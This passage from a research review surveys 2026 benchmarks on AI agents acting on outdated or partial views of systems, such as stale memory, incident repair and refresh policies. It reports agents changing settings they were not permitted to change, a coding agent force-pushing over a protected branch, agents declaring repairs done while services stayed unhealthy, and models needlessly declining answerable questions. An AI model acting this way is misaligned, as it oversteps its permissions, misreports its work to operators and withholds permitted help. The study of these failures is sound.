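Specialised memory systems mostly failed to help. LightMem, the best of the existing ones, retrieved the newer remark in 77.5% of cases for the first two kinds of question, but when a request assumed the old fact, nearly all its answers went along with it. When new information arrived and LightMem found the matching old entries, it marked only 3.3% of them for updating. Chao and colleagues' prototype decides which old entries to retire when new information arrives, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from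 8.7% to 68.0%. This suggests resolving conflicts at that point, before the agent needs the new fact for an action. Chao and colleagues also designed the test, so an independent trial would be useful.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that use tools. In its hardest tasks, the retrieved memories included the latest correct value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. *StateWise* (2026) illustrates what this could lead to with a coding agent that relies on a stored note saying a branch is unprotected. The branch has since become protected, and the agent overwrites the branch's history with a forced push.

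Where the new information appears seems to matter. In the clinic task, the current location was on the page Opus 5 was about to confirm, whereas the users' remarks in *STALE* were buried in a long history. Xu and colleagues likewise found that agents used documentation attached to the task message much more than documentation in the system prompt or the tool description.

Agrawal and Nagpal (2026), in *Agent Harness Awareness*, tested a harness that shows current information right before a decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had to either fetch a customer record by one of two equivalent routes or wait. They fetched the record in 69.4% of 72 decisions when a status table contained only neutral values, and in 95.8% when the same table showed the routes' actual recent errors and delays. In the three remaining cases, both routes were degraded and the model waited. The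 experiment shows that strong models use current information well. It does not show whether they would notice that the table was old, because the models had no older reading to disregard and the age of the data did not vary.

### Which of these tasks resemble infrastructure work?

| Test | Similar to infrastructure work | Different from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Nagpal | A choice between service routes, based on errors and delays | One read-only decision, with no change after the reading |
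| Toh and colleagues | Administration and diagnosis in a simulated system | Meaningless command names, and commands that only read |
| Zhi and colleagues | Tools that change who can access cloud files | One model and ten trials per condition |
| Liu and colleagues | Files that change after the agent has read them | Scored on general-knowledge questions, not on actions |
| Xu and colleagues | Changed interfaces, and writes that appear to succeed | Calendar, task list and mail |
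| Kadu and colleagues | A record that changes between the reading and the write | Office forms in a browser |
| Chao and colleagues | Old notes that later events have overtaken | Everyday conversation without tools |

None of these tests has an agent delete or restart real cloud resources after someone else has changed them. Noticing outdated information could be easier in infrastructure than in some of the tests, because infrastructure tools return explicit fields and often timestamps, whereas an agent has to infer from a broken leg that someone has stopped cycling. It could also be harder, because many people and programs change the same system and the outputs are long. The results are therefore better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they would happen with infrastructure agents.

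### Will better models solve the problem?

Newer models do perform better when they can see evidence that their information is out of date. When the names of commands changed, Sonnet 4.5 completed 35% of its runs and Sonnet 5 completed all of them. Sonnet 5 recovered better from its outdated beliefs, but it acted on them about as often, making 2.33 stale calls per task compared with 2.38 for Sonnet 4.5.

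More reasoning helped in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 90% at its highest. It improved mostly by trying more commands, although it could have used a shortcut: when a name runs an unexpected command, the agent can look up that command's old name and try that name next. Repeating this finds the missing command in at most six extra calls. At the highest setting, Gemini took the next step in 11.0% of its opportunities, about what random choice would give. Trial and error does little harm in a benchmark where commands only read, but an infrastructure agent could restart the wrong service with its first stale call, before it finds the right command.

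The strongest models in these studies are Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026. The results for Opus 5 come from 26 task instances with one run per condition. None of the studies tested the flagship models that followed in September, which may well respond better to alerts and timestamps.

Even a better model can't notice a change that nothing in its context reveals. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a disk, and let q be the chance that the disk has gone back into use since the agent read the list. The context is the same whether or not the disk is in use, so the model deletes with the same probability d in both cases. The chance of an unsafe deletion is then q · d, and the chance of needlessly keeping an unused disk is (1 − q)(1 − d). In the earlier example with a thirty-minute gap, q was about 26%. At that rate, a model that always deletes makes 26 unsafe deletions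 per hundred disks, one that never deletes keeps 74 unused disks, and one that deletes half the time makes 13 unsafe deletions and keeps 37 unused disks. Better reasoning can choose a sensible balance between the two kinds of error, but it can't reduce both at once.

But a better model can recognise when q is likely to be high and read the system again, as Opus 5 did with the insurance policy. If the new reading contradicts the old one, the model can tell that the old one was out of date, although the system can change again between the second reading and the write.

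## How do agents work on systems they can see only in part?

Even a reading that is seconds old can leave out the cause of a failure. When an alert shows that customers can't check out, the cause may be in any of dozens of services, in the cluster's configuration or in a node's hardware. The agent can look for it in the current settings of each resource and in telemetry, which consists of logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use) and traces (records of a request's path through the services).

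There is far too much telemetry for an agent to read in full. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) extracted half an hour of it from a public dataset and got about 2 GB. An agent therefore sees only the data it requests and has to decide when it has seen enough to act.

A simple model shows what that decision depends on. Suppose that the agent's leading explanation is right with probability p, that a repair based on a wrong explanation prolongs the outage by W minutes, and that one more reading would settle the question in r minutes. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) · W, so the agent should read first if

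(1 − p) · W > r

With p = 0.8 and W = 20, the reading is worth up to four minutes. If a wrong repair could delete data, W is so large that the agent should keep reading even when it is nearly sure. Real readings seldom settle a question completely. The rule also works only if p is realistic, because an agent that is 99% sure of the wrong cause will usually stop too early.

### Ninety faults in live clusters

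*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides 90 failure scenarios in live Kubernetes clusters that run demonstration applications, such as an online shop. It injects one or more faults, such as a wrong network port, a missing environment variable or disk read errors. In half of the runs, it also adds noise, which consists of short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another pod restarting. Two kinds of noise begin every five minutes and last two minutes each.

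The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the diagnosis names the right component, mechanism and extent. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are "yes". The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then repairs the system, and a program checks the live cluster to see whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy again.

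The table gives the results without noise, then with noise. Stratus is an agent built for operations work, and Codex is OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Reads before first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% | 21.3 → 23.9 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% | 22.7 → 24.2 |
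| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% | 18.9 → 21.2 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% | 24.8 → 27.6 |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, but only Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 became much worse at repairs. An agent can repair a system without understanding the fault, because restarting a service or reversing a recent change sometimes works. Repairs succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs after a wrong diagnosis and in 68% to 89% after a correct one. These figures imply that, without noise, 52% to 78% of failed repairs followed a wrong diagnosis and the rest followed a correct one.

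### Do agents that read more do better?

The agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before their first change to the system. Reading more was not associated with better results. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 read the most and did worst, though its poor results probably had more to do with the model than with how much it read. When both used Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code and Stratus read about equally often before acting, but Claude Code used nearly twice as many tokens and solved six percentage points more of the noise-free problems.

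A given agent tends to read more when it is having trouble. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 17 reads during the repair phase when its diagnosis had been correct and 66 when it had been wrong. Hard problems lead to both wrong diagnoses and long searches, so this doesn't show that reading is useless, and some of it probably helped. After a wrong diagnosis, that agent made 3.8 repair attempts on average and succeeded in 62% of runs. With noise, it often ran out of time, made only 1.6 attempts and succeeded in 44%. The benchmark didn't assign the number of reads at random, so its results can't show how much an additional read helps.

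Which data the agents read and how they interpreted it seem to matter more than how much they read. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the shop's frontend lacked an environment variable, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on another service, and Claude Code blamed the tracing system.

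An invalid database password caused another problem. Here the agents had seen the relevant evidence, which was that a basic network check succeeded but the connection to the database failed. A lack of memory would not explain that difference, but the agents often blamed memory anyway. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password and still concluded that memory was the cause. In terms of the stopping rule, its p was far too high, and it took later evidence as confirming its diagnosis.

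Some causes produce no symptom that would lead an agent to them. One group of problems combines two faults. The first, for example, makes a service retry failed requests so aggressively that the retries keep it overloaded. The second is a resource limit that leaves the service without spare capacity. The limit causes no error message or failed trace, so an agent finds it only by inspecting the configuration. An agent that reads only where something looks wrong will miss it, however long it reads. No agent identified both faults and how they interact.

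### Incomplete and unsafe repairs

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with narrower access. Its 20 tasks use three applications: a chat system, an online shop and a business administration system. The agent has an hour to work from a single pod, where it can read metrics and logs and has only the permissions its task requires. After the agent declares the job done, a program measures errors, delays and completed requests for three minutes under continuing traffic. The program also restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact.

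The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its trials. Across all settings, Astra averaged 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. Both models date from September 2026, so recent models have this problem too. More reasoning made little difference. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a gain that could be due to chance, while the cost per run more than doubled.

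The 1,948 failures fall into overlapping groups:

| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A fault or the damage it had caused was still there | 809 | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | 40% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 | 39% |
| The agent changed a setting it was not allowed to change | 448 | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 | 16% |

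The first row counts incomplete repairs and the fourth counts unsafe ones. Fu and colleagues don't report how often agents misdiagnosed the problem. They grade only the repair because they found automatic checks of the diagnosis too brittle. In 457 of 2,967 runs, the agent took none of the correct actions. It may have misdiagnosed the problem in many of these runs, but an agent can also know the cause and choose the wrong remedy.

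The effect of stopping the search too soon is clearest in the twelve tasks that have more than one fault. In 595 of 1,779 runs, the agent carried out only part of the repair needed. It declared the job complete in 549 of those, but only 15 passed. Agents apparently found one real fault, fixed it and assumed the incident was over. Time was rarely the obstacle, since across all tasks the median agent took its first correct action after 3.3 minutes.

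In 1,638 runs the agent took all the correct repair actions, but 41% of these runs still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining or duplicate records remained. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it went on to change something else. The agent passed 70% of the time when it made no further changes, compared with 53% when it did.

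Read-only checks after the repair showed no clear benefit either. The pass rate was 63% with fewer than five checks, 66% with five to eight, and 52% with nine or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should verify the repair under load and then make no more changes. They note that runs that finished quickly did better even within the same task, so the difference doesn't come from hard tasks taking longer. But two runs of the same task can go differently, and an agent that sees bad readings has a reason to keep checking and changing things. The advice is sensible, but the figures don't prove that the extra changes caused the failures.

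A result from database administration suggests that people can do much better than agents on these tasks, though the tasks may still be too hard for anyone. In DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

### Several faults at once

Real incidents overlap, which makes it harder to tell which evidence belongs to which fault. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about sixty faults into a running application in an hour, with about six active at any one time. Some faults arrive as ordinary-looking changes to code or configuration that pass the usual tests. Nobody tells the agent that a fault has occurred. Every two minutes it gets the full alert history and up to 110 seconds to work, and it keeps its notes between turns.

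For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for each of three steps, in order: linking an alert to the fault, naming the responsible service and the cause within it, and repairing the fault before the benchmark removes it. The final score is the average over all faults, scaled to 100 and halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. The best of ten methods, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, scored 41.3. It linked alerts to 78% of the faults and located 49%, but repaired fewer than 2%. No method repaired more than 2.4%. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5.

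The repair figure is low partly because each fault lasts only four to twelve minutes, which gives an agent a few turns at most to find and fix it. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before it reached the correct remedy, two minutes before the fault expired. Tian and colleagues also chose the load to stress the agents, not to match a typical hour, and they tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform in a normal incident.

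Alerts gave agents only a partial view of which faults were active. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. The history also keeps alerts from faults that are no longer active, so an agent has to judge which alerts still matter. As the load grew, agents mostly wrote more reports. ReAct, a simple agent, went from 4 to 36 reports per turn during the run, but only from 9 to 14 reads.

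Acting on a partial view of a system can be worse than doing nothing. With Kimi K2.5, users had 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests under four of the methods than when no agent intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods reduced the disruption, so the harm depends heavily on the model.

### Evidence that the agent had but didn't use

An agent may fail because it never read the decisive evidence or because it read it and drew the wrong conclusion. Gopal and Krishnan tried to distinguish these cases using OpenRCA, a collection of recorded failures in which the agent must identify one or more of the faulty component, the cause and the start time. In the runs they observed, the agent that comes with OpenRCA often did not examine all the available files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. This matches what happened in live clusters, but Gopal and Krishnan do not report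 how many runs showed this behavior.

The formal audit covers a different agent, the researchers' own, which gets a ready-made list of anomalies from every metrics file. Running on GPT-5.2, it solved only 12 of 70 cases, and unread metrics files can't explain the failures. A second agent then received the correct answers and looked for supporting evidence. The faulty component had anomalies on the list in 69 of the 70 cases.

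The audit shows that the relevant data was almost always present, but not that a good engineer could have identified the cause from it. Healthy components can have anomalies too, and someone who already knows the cause can build a case for it from evidence that would not otherwise single it out.

The agent did worse when instructed to favour the component whose anomaly began earliest, on the reasonable view that causes come before effects. On a second set of cases, deleting this instruction raised the number solved from 11 to 19 of 78. It also reduced the share of the agent's estimated starting times that fell on the edge of the half-hour recording, where no fault could have started, from 53% to 15%. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that a recording often begins while the system is still recovering from the previous fault. If so, the agent mistook the remains of an old failure for the start of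 a new one. These results come from a single run, and the explanation is untested.

Specific knowledge helped more. The audited cases from one deployment were used to compile rules about which metrics distinguish which faults. With these rules, the agent solved 28 of the 78 cases on another deployment, up from 11 without them. The two deployments have the same structure and types of fault, so the rules might not carry over to an unfamiliar system. Still, the result suggests that the agent had more trouble interpreting this system's data than getting it.

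### When the evidence fits more than one cause

Sometimes an agent should conclude that it can't tell what state a system is in from the data it has. For example, a flat line on a traffic graph may mean that a service is receiving no requests or that the program collecting the measurements has crashed. If both look the same to the agent, it can't determine which is true by reasoning alone. The same applies to a disk that may have gone back into use.

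*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) contains cases of this kind, though its telemetry describes the work of agents rather than servers. A simulated workflow with nine components, such as planning, memory and retrieval, has to update a particular ticket, document or order. One component selects a reference to the wrong record. Later steps follow the reference correctly, so the update succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. The model reads the trace and has to identify which event introduced the error.

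With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the event where the failure began in 97% of cases, and Qwen 3.7 Max in 34%. When the trace showed little more than event types, statuses, tool calls and the links between events, all five models still detected nearly every failure, but none found its origin in more than 0.5% of cases. They almost always identified the step where the damage became visible as the origin.

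For the ambiguous cases, Zhu and Pu took two runs with different origins and hid fields until the model's input was the same for both, character for character. A model that names one origin is then guessing, even if it is right. Zhu and Pu instructed the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. In a second version of the instructions, they also told the models to rule out alternative origins before answering. The table gives the results for the two versions in that order.

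| Model | Named an origin although the evidence fitted two | Declined although the evidence was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% → 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% → 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

These figures come from traces that still contained a lot of detail. When the traces were sparse, no model named an origin. Some models seem to assume that a detailed trace contains enough information to identify the origin. That would be a serious weakness in infrastructure work, where outputs are long and detailed even when the decisive fact is missing.

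The extra instruction helped three of the models, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol decline a third of the questions it could have answered. Needless caution also does harm during an outage. A live agent can do better than decline by looking for a reading that shows which of the two explanations is right. For the flat graph, it could check whether the measuring program is running. The models in this benchmark got one fixed trace and couldn't ask for more data.

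### A correct diagnosis and a bad decision

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) distinguishes misreading a situation from responding to it badly. It simulates an electronics importer, which is far from infrastructure but also requires the model to act on incomplete information. Each week for 26 weeks, the model reads a dashboard, orders stock and records what it believes is happening. It must infer six hidden conditions, including port congestion and a supplier's health, from noisy signs. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 per unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

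To judge the decisions, Deb and Krishnan built a reference program that sees exactly what the model sees. It keeps a probability for every hidden state, using the predict and correct steps described earlier, and chooses the cheapest action across about 200 simulated futures. At the other end of the scale is a simple ordering rule that ignores all the signs. A model's skill is its position between the two:

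skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

A score of 1 equals the reference, and a negative score means that the model did worse than the rule.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all recognised between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their skill ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23. Two of the four did worse than the simple rule, although they named problems slightly faster than the other two. In the scenarios with long-lasting problems, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks it had diagnosed correctly. The two weakest models ran out least often, but they seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth.

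Part of the gap that looks like bad decisions may come from poor estimates. A model that correctly reports port congestion may still be wrong about how long it will last. The reference program also has the true probabilities behind the simulation, whereas the models get only a description in words.

Infrastructure agents show a similar gap between diagnosis and action. R2Act, a 2026 study that Fu and colleagues cite, found that 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed failures received an invalid recovery action. Better access to telemetry would not fix those cases. The importer's actions don't affect the port, but a restart changes the system the agent is trying to understand. A poor response to a correct diagnosis can therefore make the next diagnosis harder.

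### What these benchmarks leave untested

None of the three live benchmarks gives an agent the same incident twice with only its observations changed. *SREGym* comes closest, but its noise consists of real disturbances, which change the system as well as what the agent sees. *Incident-Arena* varies the agent's access between tasks that also differ in other ways. *TelemetrySuffBench* hides fields while keeping the case fixed, but its models only read a finished trace and don't act on the system. None of these studies varies how old an observation is.

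It is therefore unknown how many failed repairs would have succeeded if the agent had seen one more log, or how many successful ones would have failed if the metrics had arrived two minutes late. To find out, researchers would need to vary what the agent observes in controlled experiments, with many runs in each condition. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested whether records of past incidents help a Kubernetes agent, and found that their own small samples had overstated the effects roughly threefold.

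## Does looking again before acting help?

The obvious remedy for an outdated view is to refresh it by querying the system again before continuing. In the disk example, the agent would reread the attachment field and delete the disk two seconds later. At the rate of change assumed earlier, this cuts the chance that the disk has gone back into use from 26% to about 0.03%. Some of the experiments also suggest that refreshing helps. GLM 5.2, for example, was right far more often in the tasks where it reread a changed file.

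But GLM itself chose when to reread the system state, and it may have done so mostly in the easier tasks. Measuring the effect of rereading requires comparing two runs that differ only in whether the agent rereads.

### The same run with and without a refresh

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, built such pairs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf. The agent ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. A quarter of the way through each task, the harness replaced one observation without changing the simulated house. The agent saw either the observation from one or two actions earlier or a message that no observation was available. In the control condition, it saw the correct ("clean") observation.

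Without a refresh, the agent completed 81.33% of 75 tasks when the observation was clean, 68.00% when it was one step old, 60.00% when it was two steps old and 72.00% when it was missing. The agent completed fewer tasks with a two-step-old observation than with none, probably because it can notice that an observation is missing and try to fill the gap, whereas an old one looks valid.

To test the refresh, Xiao and colleagues split a run into two continuations from the same state. In one, the agent carried on. In the other, the harness first executed an extra "look" action and added the result to the context. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the refresh accounts for any difference between the two. If the task fails without the refresh and succeeds with it, the refresh is a rescue. If the task succeeds without it and fails with it, the refresh is a harm. For all tasks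 together,

change in success rate = rescue rate − harm rate

An average near zero can therefore mean that refreshing does nothing, or that it saves many runs and ruins about as many. The main results come from 106 tasks, a different set from the 75 above:

| Observation | Rescues | Harms | Change in success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 6 | −3.77 points | −9.43 to +0.94 |
| Two steps stale | 17 | 10 | +6.60 points | −2.83 to +16.04 |

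Refreshing seems to help when the observation is stale and hurt when it is clean, but the intervals for both effects include zero. If rescues and harms were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time. In a separate set of 100 tasks, the change from refreshing was 0.00 points for clean observations and +4.00 for stale ones.

These estimates also suggest roughly when an agent should refresh every time. If a share s of its observations is stale, refreshing every time changes expected success by 6.60 · s − 3.77 · (1 − s) points, which is positive only if s exceeds about 36%. Few agents receive that many stale observations. With the figures from the other 100 tasks, however, refreshing every time would raise expected success at any s above zero, so the break-even point is very uncertain.

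The experiment also differs from the disk example in three ways. Nobody else changes the house, so the "stale" observation is only what the agent saw earlier in its own walk through it. The refresh comes at a scheduled point in the run, not right before an irreversible action. The experiment also counts every failure equally, whereas an operator would rather have several unfinished clean-ups than one deleted database.

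### Why would a correct reading do harm?

When the observation was clean, the extra look could give the agent little or no new information, yet it changed the outcome of 8 of the 106 tasks. It also added an action and some text to the context, which can affect a small model's later choices. Some of the tasks with stale observations that succeeded only with the extra look may have succeeded for the same reason.

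Xiao and colleagues compared a full refresh with a variant that performed the look but hid its result from the agent. They used 67 tasks and intervened four actions after an observation that was two steps out of date. The full refresh raised success by 13.43 percentage points (95% interval 4.48 to 22.39), and the variant raised it by 10.45 (1.49 to 20.90). The variant rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued, so the agent didn't need to see the current state of the room in those eight.

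By that point, though, the agent had taken four more actions and received a normal observation after each, so it probably knew most of what the look would have shown. The result is therefore weak evidence about refreshing immediately after a stale observation, when the content should matter most. It also doesn't show what did help. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan without querying the house raised success by only 1.49 points, so reconsidering alone does not fully explain the improvement. Testing a variant that adds a meaningless line of text would show how many rescues come from any disturbance to the run.

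But if a colleague has attached the disk in the meantime, the agent can learn this only from the content of the new reading.

### Refreshing only when it seems worthwhile

Since blanket refreshing has a cost, Xiao and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to refresh. It consists of three small statistical models that use signs such as repeated actions, lack of progress and mismatches between actions and observations. They estimate the probability that the agent has received a faulty observation, the probability p₀ that the task will succeed without a refresh, and the probability p₁ that it will succeed with one. The policy then computes

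u = (1 − p₀) · p₁ − 2 · p₀ · (1 − p₁)

The first term is large when the run is likely to fail and a refresh is likely to save it. The second is large when the run is likely to succeed and a refresh is likely to make it fail, and it is doubled to penalize harm. The policy refreshes at most once per run, and only if u is at least zero, a faulty observation is at least 87.6% likely, and the predicted chance of failure is above a low threshold. The condition u ≥ 0 means that a refresh must at least double the odds of success.

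Across 300 runs (75 tasks, each under all four conditions), the policy raised overall success from 70.33% to 73.33%. It turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, for a net gain of 3.00 points (95% interval 0.67 to 5.67). Most of the gain came when the observation was two steps out of date, where success rose from 60.00% to 69.33%. The policy never refreshed when the observation was clean.

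It is less clear that predicting the benefit of a refresh helps more than just spotting faulty observations. A policy that only looked for faults and refreshed about as often gained 2.00 points, with 6 rescues and no harms. The 1.00-point difference between the two policies has an interval of −0.67 to 2.67, which includes zero.

Spotting faults may also be easier here than in a cloud account. The stale observation is a copy of one that the agent received two actions earlier, and the policy's inputs include how novel each observation is. An old list of disks contains no similar sign that it is out of date. The policy also learned from paired runs in which failures did no harm, and an operator can't collect such runs by letting an agent delete production disks.

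### Shortening the gap between check and action

Security researchers call a flaw that lets someone exploit the check-use gap a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerability. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for these vulnerabilities in agents using TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks they built with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks could lead the agent to read something and later rely on it. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

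Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, one of which rewrites the user's request, for example to ask the agent to confirm the state immediately before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. They think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice. Another reason may be that a plan to read the state again and then act still has a gap between the two steps, however short, and so can count as vulnerable.

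Another defence monitors the agent's tool calls. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and labels pairs of tools that could form a risky check and action. The monitor stops the agent when such a pair comes up. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The tool descriptions alone don't show whether the second call relies on the first.

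The remaining defence merges the check and the action into one tool, so the model no longer runs between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. It suits conditions that a programmer can write down in advance, such as "delete this disk if its attachment field is empty", but not decisions that need the model's judgement, such as whether a disk holds the only copy of the payroll.

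With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66 tasks. They may count only the vulnerabilities the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, both figures miss most of the vulnerable runs. The benchmark also counts opportunities for harm rather than actual harm.

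### What a fresh reading can't guarantee

Some actions follow the decision by hours, because they wait for approval or for a maintenance window. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, derive a limit on how much a fresh reading helps in such cases. Let a be the age of the evidence when the agent decides, g the time from the decision to the action, and r the constant average rate at which a fact changes. The probability that the fact still holds at the time of the action is

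exp(−r · a) · exp(−r · g) ≤ exp(−r · g)

A refresh before the decision can reduce a to zero but doesn't affect g, so the right-hand side is an upper bound however fresh the view is at decision time. If the action depends on several facts that change independently, their rates add up and the bound is lower.

Suppose an agent schedules a database migration for six hours from now. The migration is safe as long as five facts hold, each of which changes on average once every five days. If the agent last checked these facts two hours ago, the chance that all five still hold when the migration starts is about 72%. Checking again just before scheduling the migration raises this to 78%, and only information that arrives later can raise it further. Like the earlier calculation for the disks, this one assumes a constant rate of change.

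An agent that is still running at the end of the six hours can look again, which removes most of g, but it has to know where to look. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant decides at 13:05 that its user should have dinner at a certain restaurant at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces that a substation will shut down that evening. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, but the notice mentions neither the district nor the restaurant, so rereading the restaurant's details would not reveal the problem. Infrastructure has many such dependencies. For example, a planned restart may rely on a standby server whose network another team is about to change.

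### Getting news to a decision already made

Merimi and colleagues propose keeping a ledger of pending decisions. Each entry records what the agent chose, when the action is due, the deadline for revising it, and background facts about what it depends on. When news arrives, a search program matches it against the entries, and the model reconsiders only the decisions with a match. When making a decision, a model can also write "watch conditions", short descriptions of events that would spoil the plan. For a disk due for deletion, these might include "a machine attaches this disk" and "a restore job names it".

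They break down the accuracy A of the final decisions as follows:

A = (1 − π) · K + π · [ρ · S + (1 − ρ) · L]

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, and K is the share of the remaining decisions that the model rightly keeps. For decisions that should change, ρ is the probability that the decisive news arrives, S is the probability that the model switches if the news arrives, and L is the probability that the model switches if the news doesn't arrive.

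The main test has 128 invented decisions about restaurants, trains, hikes and shop pickups, half of which should change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the watch conditions for all three models. In the table, "Everything" means the model receives all the news unfiltered. The last row uses the correct answers to select exactly the related notices, and the other rows with news use keyword matching.

| News the model receives | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
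|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Names the option | 25% | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Matches the decision's text | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Matches any background fact | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Matches a watch condition | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Everything | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Exactly the related notices | 100% | 99.2% | 70.3% | 59.4% |

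The 50% in the first row follows from the design, because a decision stays as it is when no news arrives. Once the decisive notice arrived, all three models switched in at least 90.6% of cases. They differed mainly in K, the rate at which they left sound decisions alone. Given exactly the related notices, Claude kept all the sound decisions, while Qwen kept 40.6% and Ministral 18.8%. With ρ and S both equal to 1, the formula gives Ministral 0.5 · 0.188 + 0.5 = 59.4%, as in the table.

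The weaker models mostly made timing errors. They dropped every decision where a related disruption would end before the activity began, although they had been instructed to ignore such notices. An infrastructure agent with the same weakness would cancel tonight's migration because of an outage that ended this morning.

Weaker models thus get some decisions wrong that they would have got right with less information, much as Qwen3-14B failed some tasks only after an unnecessary look. Stronger models may mostly avoid this problem. In an easier test with 75 decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol got every one right even when it received every notice, about 128 per decision. If the same holds for refreshes, the harms that Xiao and colleagues found are due more to the small models than to refreshing.

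The ledger can only route updates about dependencies that someone has recorded. In these tests, the background facts always included the decisive dependency, but engineers often discover such dependencies only during an outage.

### Plans that outlive their facts

A refresh can also return the right facts in time and still fail, because the agent follows a plan based on the old ones. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) give an example in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*. A planning agent stores a shipping plan based on version 3 of an order, and the customer then cancels, which creates version 4. Another agent retrieves the latest order and the latest plan, but it ships the goods because the plan is still based on version 3.

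For each fact x that an action depends on, Chen and colleagues distinguish three versions: F(x), the one the plan was based on; C(x), the acting agent's own copy; and H(x), the current one, held by the fact's owner. The agent's memory is current if C(x) = H(x) for every x, and the plan is current if F(x) = H(x) for every x. In the shipping example, C and H are version 4 and F is version 3, so an ordinary freshness check passes even though the plan is outdated. The DataTalks.Club agent was probably in a similar position, because its plan to run the destroy command made sense only for the state file it had since replaced.

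In 30 test workflows with five agents running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 25 of the acting agents held both the revised requirement and a plan based on the original, without being forced to. Of these, 15 followed the old plan and took the wrong action, and 10 took the right one despite the old plan. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after seeing the runs, so they treat the result as motivation for the controlled tests that followed.

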